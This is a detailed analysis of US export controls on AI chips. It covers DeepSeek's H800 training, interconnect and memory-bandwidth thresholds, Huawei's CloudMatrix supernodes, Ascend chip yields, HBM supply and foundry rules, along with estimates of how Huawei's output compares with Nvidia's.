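DeepSeek-V3 shows that the 2022 limit on how fast chips can exchange data did not stop a skilled company from training a model close to the best of its time. It is much weaker evidence for several other claims people have used it to support.

The H800 has all of the H100's computing speed for AI, so DeepSeek's use of 2,048 H800s does not show that many weak chips can replace a few strong ones. A buyer would need about 13,700 H20s to match the peak rate of those H800s. Slower links probably increase the number of chips needed by far less. For instance, if full-speed links would have raised DeepSeek's utilization from 39 to 50 percent, then with the slower links it needed 28 percent more chips for the same output.

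The penalty is unknown because DeepSeek did not publish a matching run on H100s. Much of its engineering also dealt with the network between servers, where the H800 was no worse than the H100. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight network adapters in each server as compensation for the slower internal links, but Nvidia's H100 servers also have eight adapters of the same speed. Overlapping communication with computation and limiting where tokens go would therefore have helped on H100s as well.

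The cluster was also small compared with those of leading developers, who were already using tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept DeepSeek to just over two thousand. By DeepSeek's own account, the controls limited the size of its cluster. Its papers therefore don't show how well its methods work on a much larger one.

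The case also does not show that anyone could have done this for $5.6 million, a figure the press widely repeated. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, and stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen pointed out in *Written Testimony* to a US House committee that hundreds of experiments came before the final run.

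DeepSeek also had unusual experience. Its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had reportedly acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had long worked on making data centers faster, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A less experienced company might have lost much more to the slow links in 2024. The limit has since become less effective against such companies, because DeepSeek published its methods and publicly released its communication software.

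### Why BIS dropped the test

BIS removed the link test in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. In its press release, BIS cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, BIS explained a little more specifically that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. This describes the A800 and H800 well, and DeepSeek's results later supported it.

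The transfer rate had also confused exporters, one of whom asked BIS to define it and explain how to calculate it. In its published reply, BIS said that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. The revised entry contains no such parameter, so the reply is probably left over from an earlier draft.

Without the link test, the A800 and the H800 fell under 3A090.a on their computing scores alone.

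The 2022 rule let Nvidia keep a chip's full computing speed if it slowed the links, while the 2023 rule required it to cut computing speed and gave it no reason to slow the links. The H20's links are 50 percent faster than the 2022 threshold, but the 2022 test would not have covered the chip either, because its computing score was too low.

### The H20 and the return of bandwidth

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chips "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. Five days later, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely (MLex, *Nvidia faces license requirement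 as US restricts H20 chip sales to China*, 2025). The controls also applied to AMD's MI308 (Fortune, 2025).

The filing describes the threshold by reference to the H20, which means 4,000 GB/s for memory and 900 GB/s for links, but does not state a figure in gigabytes per second. It also does not explain how to weigh a "combination" of the two. Another chip designer could not work out from the filing exactly how much slower a new product would have to be.

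The 2025 requirement fixed the main weakness of the 2022 test because it had no computing condition that designers could use to avoid the controls. It also counted the memory connections that BIS had left out in 2022. This made it well suited to controlling the H20, whose appeal was its bandwidth. According to TechPowerUp, an expert quoted by Reuters judged that the H20 was behind Huawei's Ascend 910B in some kinds of arithmetic but ahead in link speed.

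Buyers valued this combination. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended April 27, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments after the license requirement reduced demand.

In July 2025, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune reported. It later approved limited exports, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips still set a ceiling on memory bandwidth.

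### Bandwidth as a basis for controls

A limit on link speed has a clear advantage over a limit on computing speed because it targets aggregation directly. It is also easy to check at the point of sale, and a buyer cannot add faster links to a finished chip. The 2022 test counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except its memory links, so a buyer could not get around it with a better external network.

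The main weakness of limiting link speed is that software can make up for slow links. Engineers have many ways to raise a chip's utilization, but no scheduling method can push it past its peak computing rate. A link limit also doesn't restrict work that needs little communication between chips. A company that serves a model small enough to fit on one chip can run thousands of separate copies with almost no traffic between them.

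Slow links make large models harder to serve, and overlapping communication with computation helps less than it does in training. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. Overlap keeps the chips busy with other users' requests, but it does not shorten the wait for any one user.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this matters for DeepSeek-V3. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers that goes to nine experts, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a 50 GB/s network, one layer's exchange takes

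(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

Two batches take turns, so each layer needs about 242 microseconds and all 61 layers need 14.8 milliseconds, which limits a user to at most 67 tokens per second. With the links in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which carry 900 GB/s in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical, and real systems are slower.

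Chips just under the 2022 threshold could carry almost 300 GB/s in each direction. By the same formula, a rack of 72 such chips would have a limit of roughly 400 tokens per second, a third of the NVL72's. That is still six times what DeepSeek could get from its network, so the number of chips that share the fast links matters as well as the speed of each link.

Slow links do not prevent a company from serving many users at once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek averaged 1,850 output tokens per second for each H800, spread over many conversations. DeepSeek found that during output generation, the speed of reading memory limited the model's experts more than arithmetic did. This supports including memory bandwidth in the 2025 requirement.

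Software can recover some of the lost speed here too. DeepSeek-V3 can predict an extra token and then check it. Because 80 to 90 percent of these predictions are right, it generates answers about 1.8 times as fast.

The difference between training and serving has also become less sharp. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, so users notice slow output more. Developers improve these models through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Zhao and colleagues identify the speed of producing those answers as a critical bottleneck. A limit on bandwidth could therefore slow this kind of training more than it slowed the main training run of DeepSeek-V3.

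## How many weaker chips become one system

How fast the links between chips must be depends on how engineers divide the model's work among them. They use four main methods, and a large training run usually combines several.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text, and the groups combine their corrections to the parameters after every step. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, as DeepSeek did. Tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided when training on H800s, splits each layer, so the chips must add up their partial results before any of them can continue. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a model such as DeepSeek-V3 on different chips, so each token's data travels to its experts and back in almost every layer.

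### What each method sends over the links

A hypothetical model has 700 billion parameters and 60 layers. Between layers, it represents each token as 7,000 two-byte numbers, or 14 kilobytes. In training, each token goes through the layers twice, forward to make a prediction and backward to calculate the corrections. The table shows an estimate of how much data the chips send in total for each token.

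| Method | Example | What the chips send | Data per token (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Each layer on 8 chips | Partial results, four times per layer | 47 |
| Expert | 8 experts per token, all on other chips | Token data to the experts and back, in both directions of training | 27 |
| Pipeline | 16 stages | Token data across 15 boundaries, once each way | 0.4 |
| Data | 8 copies, 60 million tokens per step | Corrections for every parameter, once per step | 0.3 |

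With the usual method of adding up partial results, eight chips send 14 times the original 14 kilobytes, or 196 kilobytes in total. Four rounds in each of 60 layers come to 47 megabytes. Pipeline parallelism sends about a hundredth as much data, because the 14 kilobytes cross each boundary only twice.

The two methods that send little data, pipeline and data parallelism, both have limits. In a simple pipeline with 16 stages and 64 small batches per step, each chip is idle for 15 of every 79 time slots, or 19 percent of the time, while the pipeline fills and empties. Adding stages increases the idle share. Data parallelism requires every group of chips to have enough memory for a whole copy of the model, and it needs more text per step as the number of copies grows. Beyond some point, larger steps improve the model less per token.

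Engineers therefore also use tensor and expert parallelism, and try to keep both inside the scale-up domain. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, the networks between servers in older clusters suit data and pipeline parallelism. As a result, many operators confine tensor and expert parallelism to a single server, which often has only eight chips.

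### What a larger scale-up domain changes

CloudMatrix 384 extends the fast links used within a server across 48 servers. Each of its Ascend 910C chips can send 350 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to other chips in the system but only 50 GB/s to chips outside it, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei and SiliconFlow report that bandwidth between servers in the system is less than 3 percent lower than within a server.

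The effect on utilization can be large. Suppose a chip with the 910C's peak rate of 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second processes 10,000 tokens of the model above. One layer takes about 42 trillion operations, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 would need. If the chip reaches half its peak rate while computing, the layer takes 108 milliseconds.

For the same layer, the chip sends about 4.5 gigabytes to and from experts. This takes 90 milliseconds at 50 GB/s but only 13 at 350 GB/s. If the chip computes and communicates in turn, its utilization is

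- slow links: 50% × 108 ÷ (108 + 90) = 27%
- fast links: 50% × 108 ÷ (108 + 13) = 45%

The chip therefore does about 1.6 times as much useful work with the faster links. Communicating and computing at the same time, as DeepSeek did on its H800s, can hide much of the delay on slow links.

A weaker chip also needs less link speed to stay busy, because it takes longer to compute each batch. One of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, with a peak rate of 2,500 trillion operations per second, would finish the same layer in about 34 milliseconds. On the 50 GB/s network, it would spend most of its time waiting, even with perfect overlap. Huawei's links inside the scale-up domain are slower than Nvidia's but still fast enough for its slower chips. The 910C has about 25 percent more bandwidth there, relative to its computing speed, than the Blackwell chip.

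### When adding chips stops helping

A system's useful rate is R = N × p × u. Adding chips raises N but can lower the utilization u, because each chip has less computing to do while communication takes as long as before or longer.

Suppose one training step takes a single chip 8,000 seconds of computing, chips reach 50 percent of their peak rate while computing, and communication adds 2 milliseconds to the step for every chip in the cluster. The last column of the table is N times u, the useful rate as a multiple of one chip's peak.

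| Chips | Computing (seconds) | Communication (seconds) | Whole step (seconds) | Utilization | N × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 47% | 235 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 40% | 400 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 25% | 500 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10% | 400 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 chips makes the system 70 percent faster, but the next doubling adds only 25 percent. Beyond 2,000 chips the system gets slower, and 4,000 chips do no more useful work than 1,000. If the links were seven times as fast, the system's speed would peak at about 5,300 chips.

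Operators of real clusters can delay this point by giving each chip more text to process per step, so that computing time does not shrink as the cluster grows, and by arranging the work so that most communication stays within small groups of chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 220 billion parameters on Aurora, a US supercomputer with Intel chips. They went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (each tile is half a chip) with a scaling efficiency of about 90 percent, so 32 times as many tiles did about 29 times as much work. This percentage is relative to the 384-tile run and doesn't measure how efficient that run was.

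### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) summarises Huawei's approach as using five times as many chips as Nvidia, each with a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip. The table compares the two systems. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
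| TPP of each chip | 12,480 | 40,000 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 300 | 180 |
| Aggregate TPP | 4.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips:

CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 780 × 16 = 4,792,320

GB200 NVL72: 72 × 2,500 × 16 = 2,880,000

Nvidia's chip has 3.2 times the TPP of Huawei's 910C, but Huawei's system has an aggregate score two thirds higher than Nvidia's. Only the per-chip score counts under ECCN 3A090.

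The Huawei figures are estimates, and the true total may be somewhat lower. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at Huawei and Zhejiang University, calculates utilization from a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second for each of the 910C's two dies. That peak would put the aggregate TPP at 4.3 million, still well above the NVL72's.

Nvidia has since caught up on this measure. Its newer GB300 NVL72 also has 72 chips, and Nvidia lists 1,080 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit arithmetic for it, which gives an aggregate TPP of 4.3 million. However, its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are the same as the older rack's, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. TPP takes the highest result at any bit length, so faster 4-bit arithmetic raised the score by half, but a developer who trains in 16 bits would gain no computing speed.

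The comparison also depends on what counts as one system. Two GB200 racks have an aggregate TPP of 5.8 million, more than one CloudMatrix, although the fast links do not connect the two racks. The total for 384 of Nvidia's chips would be 15.4 million. CloudMatrix leads a single GB200 rack because Huawei put more chips into one scale-up domain, but Nvidia's customers can buy more racks.

Huawei's larger memory total lets one system hold a larger model during training. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, the corrections to them and the optimizer's records of earlier corrections. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters therefore needs about 26 terabytes, before counting any working data. This fits in one CloudMatrix, while a GB200 rack has about half the memory required.

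CloudMatrix shows that a company can make up for using chips a third as fast as the best. It is weaker evidence about chips below the US thresholds, which are much less powerful. A system of Nvidia H20s, for example, would need more than 1,200 chips to match the aggregate TPP of one GB200 rack, over three times as many as Huawei has joined in CloudMatrix. Huawei can use the 910C, which is above the thresholds, because it does not need a US seller.

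### Training on Ascend systems

Chinese companies trained large models on Ascend chips before they had supernodes. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips in China Telecom's TeleChat project, with eight chips per server and a 200-gigabit network between servers. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that China Telecom and Huawei trained a later model with more than a trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend devices.

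*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a comparable run at Huawei, whose engineers trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They reached 30.0 percent utilization, up from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips. Total output rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. The extra chips account for a factor of 1.5 and better utilization for a factor of 1.6.

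Part of the improvement came from fitting the model to the hardware. Before training, the engineers simulated about 10,000 possible designs on the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and chose one that ran well. They split each layer across eight chips and the whole model into 16 pipeline stages. They also sent tokens to experts in separate steps for traffic between servers and traffic within them, and overlapped both with computing.

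The best evidence of training on CloudMatrix itself comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the AI training team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an already trained model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and gave it further training (post-training) that adapted all of its parameters to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The model's average score on four tests in that field rose from 70 to 77 percent.

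The team measured utilization of 34.22 percent, up from 11.67 percent with the publicly available training setup it started from. This made the same chips 2.9 times as productive. These are the team's own measurements of post-training, so they do not show that anyone has trained a model of this size from scratch on CloudMatrix.

The team found that before these improvements, communication took up 52 percent of the total time that the processors spent on their tasks. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 48 percent of that communication time, pipeline parallelism for 37 percent and expert parallelism for 15 percent. Pipeline parallelism had a large share even though it sends little data, mainly because chips had to wait for earlier stages to finish. The team attributes expert parallelism's small share to the supernode's fast links.

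For this reason the team decided against a version of DualPipe, the schedule that DeepSeek had used to hide expert traffic on its H800s and one of its main workarounds. DualPipe would have sped up a part of the work that, with fast links, was no longer a major bottleneck. It would also have required each processor to hold two parts of the model, and the team was already using more than 50 of the 64 gigabytes of memory on each 910C die.

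Each die's small memory also lowered utilization, because the team initially had to split each layer over four dies, which increased the traffic between them. The team later split part of each layer over only two dies and moved some of the optimizer's data to the servers' ordinary memory. A supernode can therefore have plenty of memory in total and still lose time because each die has too little.

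Much of the lost time arose within individual chips rather than in the links between them. One step of the model's attention calculation, which determines how tokens affect one another, took 17 percent of computing time while the arithmetic units were mostly idle, waiting for data from the chip's own memory. The team rewrote this and many smaller operations to move less data. Such problems also lower utilization on a single chip, and a larger scale-up domain does not solve them.

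Sun and colleagues report a lower utilization, 19.1 percent, from a full-size system. They trained a model with 505 billion parameters on 384 Ascend 910C chips in an Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which has the same number of chips and servers as CloudMatrix 384. The chips spent 65 percent of each step computing and 31 percent on communication that did not overlap with computing, and were idle for the rest. Even without that communication time, utilization would have been only about 28 percent.

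In the same paper, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters and no separate experts reached 48 percent utilization on 64 chips. The gap is consistent with utilization falling as models and systems grow, but the two models differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

Sun and colleagues' large run processed 36 billion tokens per day. At that rate, one supernode would need more than 13 months to process the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3. Training a leading model in a reasonable time therefore takes many supernodes, connected by a network that Sun and colleagues say has about a tenth of the bandwidth inside a supernode. Their software is designed to divide each copy of the model within one supernode and use data parallelism between supernodes, so that the heaviest traffic stays on the fast links.

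These utilization figures are not unusually low. DeepSeek achieved 39 percent on its H800s, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady training on Nvidia's B300, a much faster chip. The models and counting methods differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the chips, but they suggest that software and model design can affect utilization as much as the choice of chip.

### Serving models on CloudMatrix

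The large scale-up domain is most clearly useful for serving models. Huawei and SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3, on CloudMatrix. They spread its experts over 320 dies, one per die, so no die had to run several in turn.

Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second while users waited less than 50 milliseconds for each token. DeepSeek averaged slightly less, 1,850, on each H800, although the 910C has about a fifth less computing speed. The comparison favours Huawei somewhat, because its figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's is an average from its public service. Even on a supernode, answering each user faster greatly reduces total output. When Huawei and SiliconFlow cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip.

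About ten large Chinese companies had reportedly adopted CloudMatrix by July 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Unveil CloudMatrix 384*.

### Costs that grow with the number of chips

Joining chips can make up for each chip's low computing rate and small memory if the links are good enough. But it does not make any chip more efficient, and it adds parts that can fail. CloudMatrix draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the GB200 rack, and uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of peak computing rate. It reportedly costs about $8 million.

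Failures become more frequent as a system grows. If each chip and its links fail once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure every five hours. A cluster with 32,000 weaker chips and the same peak rate has one about every 94 minutes. A failure can stop the whole training run until engineers or software replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. Training can also be slow after a restart. In the Beam training run, this reduced average utilization from 21 to 18 percent.

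Huawei's design adds to this risk because it relies on optical links, which need a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. CloudMatrix has 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optical transceivers and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They also consider software that prevents network failures one of China's strengths, so Huawei may manage the problem better than Nvidia expected to.

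The number of chips needed for a given amount of work also remains high. Suppose a developer wants the useful output of 1,000 GB200 chips running at 40 percent utilization, which is 1,000 petaFLOPS. The developer would need about 3,700 Ascend 910Cs at the 34 percent utilization that the Shenzhen team measured, or about 7,400 at the rate Sun and colleagues measured. If the Nvidia chips ran at only the 21 percent reported for the B300, both numbers would fall by almost half, but the developer would still need roughly two to four Ascend chips per Nvidia chip.

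## Why the supply of chips becomes the limit

A company that needs two to four Ascend chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip also needs more wafers, memory and packaging. Linking weaker chips therefore makes up for their lower performance only by using more of them, and other US controls limit how many chips are available. This is the main reply to the claim that supernodes defeat the controls.

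Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing rate of 23 million H100s. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so Huawei would need about 46 million of them to match that total, but it will probably make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types. China does not need to match Nvidia's worldwide sales, but matching even a tenth of them would take about 4.6 million Ascend 950s.

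### From wafers to supernodes

Foundries print chips on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. CSET calculated that 120 dies of the original Ascend 910, at 456 square millimetres each, fit on one wafer. By a similar calculation, a wafer holds about 80 dies for the Ascend 910C (665 square millimetres each) or 140 for the Ascend 950 (400 square millimetres each), and both chips need two dies.

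Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. If defects fall at random, a simple estimate is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Larger dies do much worse. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory with a 70 percent yield on Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chip would get only 12 percent on an 800-square-millimetre die. The same defect rate gives about 18 percent for a 910C die and 35 percent for a 950 die.

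SMIC does not publish its yields, so the table also includes a case with fewer defects, in which half of the 910C dies work. The table starts from 10,000 wafers and assumes that 80 percent of packaged chips work, as Epoch AI does for earlier Ascend chips.

| | 910C, more defects | 950, more defects | 910C, fewer defects | 950, fewer defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies printed | 800,000 | 1,400,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 |
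| Yield | 18% | 35% | 50% | 66% |
| Good dies | 144,000 | 490,000 | 400,000 | 924,000 |
| Working chips | 58,000 | 196,000 | 160,000 | 370,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 45,000 | 99,000 | 126,000 | 187,000 |
| Complete supernodes | 150 | 23 | 416 | 45 |

The 910C supernodes are CloudMatrix systems with 384 chips. Those for the 950 are Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, which hold 8,192.

When defects are more common, a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, even though each 950 is slower. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The simple formula somewhat underestimates the number of usable dies, because a manufacturer can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The Ascend 910B has 20 to 25 active cores, down from 30 to 32 in the original 910. According to CSET, Huawei either switched off cores because of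 poor yields or designed a smaller die to save capacity.

If wafers were the only limit, Huawei could make a lot of chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. At the 2026 rate, a tenth of a year's capacity would produce between about 400,000 chips, if they were 910Cs with a higher defect rate, and 2.7 million, if they were 950s with a lower one.

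Memory is much scarcer than dies. Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, or roughly 650 to 780 CloudMatrix systems. They estimated that with unlimited memory, China would have enough dies for more than 5 million chips.

### Controls on memory and machines

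Paragraph 3A090.c, the HBM control of December 2024, applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The Ascend 910B uses an older type, HBM2E, which provides about 400 gigabytes per second per stack, according to CSET. A stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 3.6, so even this older memory is over the threshold. Because the test is based on area, a seller cannot avoid it by dividing the same memory into smaller stacks.

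LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops, is far below the threshold, and CXMT makes it in large volumes. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used something similar in the Ascend 950PR, the version of its 2026 chip that it could make without HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. Huawei intends it mainly for reading users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than writing answers does. The HBM control therefore made these chips less useful but did not stop Huawei from making them.

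Controls on chipmaking machines reduce the quality and quantity of chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its 2026 chips.

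But these controls have large gaps. Patel and colleagues point out that China can still buy older lithography machines capable of making 7-nanometre-class chips. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US rules six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile machines. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of machines, and as of September 2025 BIS had not put it on the Entity List.

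Companies on the list can also still buy through affiliates in some cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) again delays the rule covering companies at least half owned by listed firms, until January 10, 2027.

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government also saw memory as the main problem. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

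### Dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea

Much of Huawei's chip output in 2024 and 2025 relied on TSMC rather than Chinese factories. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and CSET found that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its Ascend chip for production at SMIC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei then bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

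Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC this way. They count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two. Those chips needed at most about 2.2 million working dies, or 2.8 million if a fifth failed in packaging. By these estimates, the TSMC dies could have supplied all of Huawei's Ascend production in both years, although Huawei also used dies from SMIC.

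The same researchers believe that Huawei used other shell companies to have TSMC make the switches that connect the chips in CloudMatrix. If so, Huawei depended on foreign factories for both the chips and the switches, and making the switches at SMIC would have left less capacity there for its AI chips.

The foreign memory came mainly from Samsung. BIS announced the HBM control on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, of the 13 million that China obtained from all suppliers. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

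Some HBM also reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues report that the distributors CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied it inside non-functional chips. The distributors may have used this method because the control excludes memory packaged with a processor. The researchers believe this route has since closed. The quantities are very uncertain, because Epoch AI had to estimate them from unusual jumps in the distributors' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

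Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up both its stockpile and the HBM smuggled in 2025 during 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of these, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and the smuggled HBM would be enough for another 150,000.

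### The foundry rule and its 2026 change

In the Sophgo case, a foundry did not know, or did not find out, who its real customer was. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with the rule that presumes a foundry's advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a. BIS (2025) said its earlier guidance had failed for several reasons. It had warned foundries about chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the 3A090 thresholds. Customers could also misstate a chip's performance, and their contracts sometimes barred the foundry from examining the design.

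Another problem was that a customer could order dies just below the warning level, then pay another company to combine them in a package that exceeded the 3A090 thresholds. The new rule's transistor limit, 30 billion for most chips, therefore applies to the finished package.

BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers whose datasheets foundries could rely on, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Companies headquartered in China cannot join either list, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. Designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries could count as "authorized" without individual approval if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Since April 13, 2026, they have also had to apply for full approval, and they keep authorized status for only 180 days after applying.

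Despite the transistor count, buyers could still order many small chips through a company outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome the presumption, alongside new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The change took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that foundries can no longer use the transistor count for designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Only approved or authorized designers can still overcome the presumption. 이 reports that the aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting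 designs into chips below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

This responds directly to aggregation, but it restricts who can order small chips rather than how many they can order. It also affects ordinary businesses, including smaller designers that had relied on the transistor count. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

The change may affect Chinese phone makers too. Patel and colleagues noted that Xiaomi and Oppo had phone chips made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. If these companies now need a license for such chips and cannot get one, they may turn to SMIC. That would have little effect on Ascend production while memory is the main limit, but it could matter more once China makes enough HBM.

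### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four for 2025 and by even more for 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, uses a median and an aggressive scenario in its main comparison. The table lists both with the other estimates. The Commerce Department's figure, which McGuire cites, covers all Chinese AI chips, not only Huawei's.

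| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | none given | Official statement in June 2025 |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | High end of public estimates, with growth |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | Twice the median |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only | Supplies of dies and HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Separate estimate for each source of memory |

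CSET did not estimate output. McGuire also attributes a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, the firm behind Patel and colleagues' work. Patel and colleagues put that year's figure at 805,000 and call the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark". The range of 200,000 to 300,000 is close to their forecast for 2026.

The 2026 forecasts differ mainly because they include chips with different kinds of memory. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million includes 750,000 950PRs, which Huawei chose to build with slower memory instead of HBM. It also includes 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM. Only the remaining 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM, a number very close to Patel and colleagues' forecast. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and assumed no further smuggling.

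Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. McGuire's aggressive scenario also gives about 4 percent for 2026. It includes more Huawei chips, but the result is similar partly because it includes more Nvidia chips too. McGuire expects the figure to fall to 2 percent in 2027, or 1 percent in the median scenario, as Nvidia's chips improve.

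How Huawei's chip output compares with Nvidia's depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in computing rate but 3.2 percent in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating answers.

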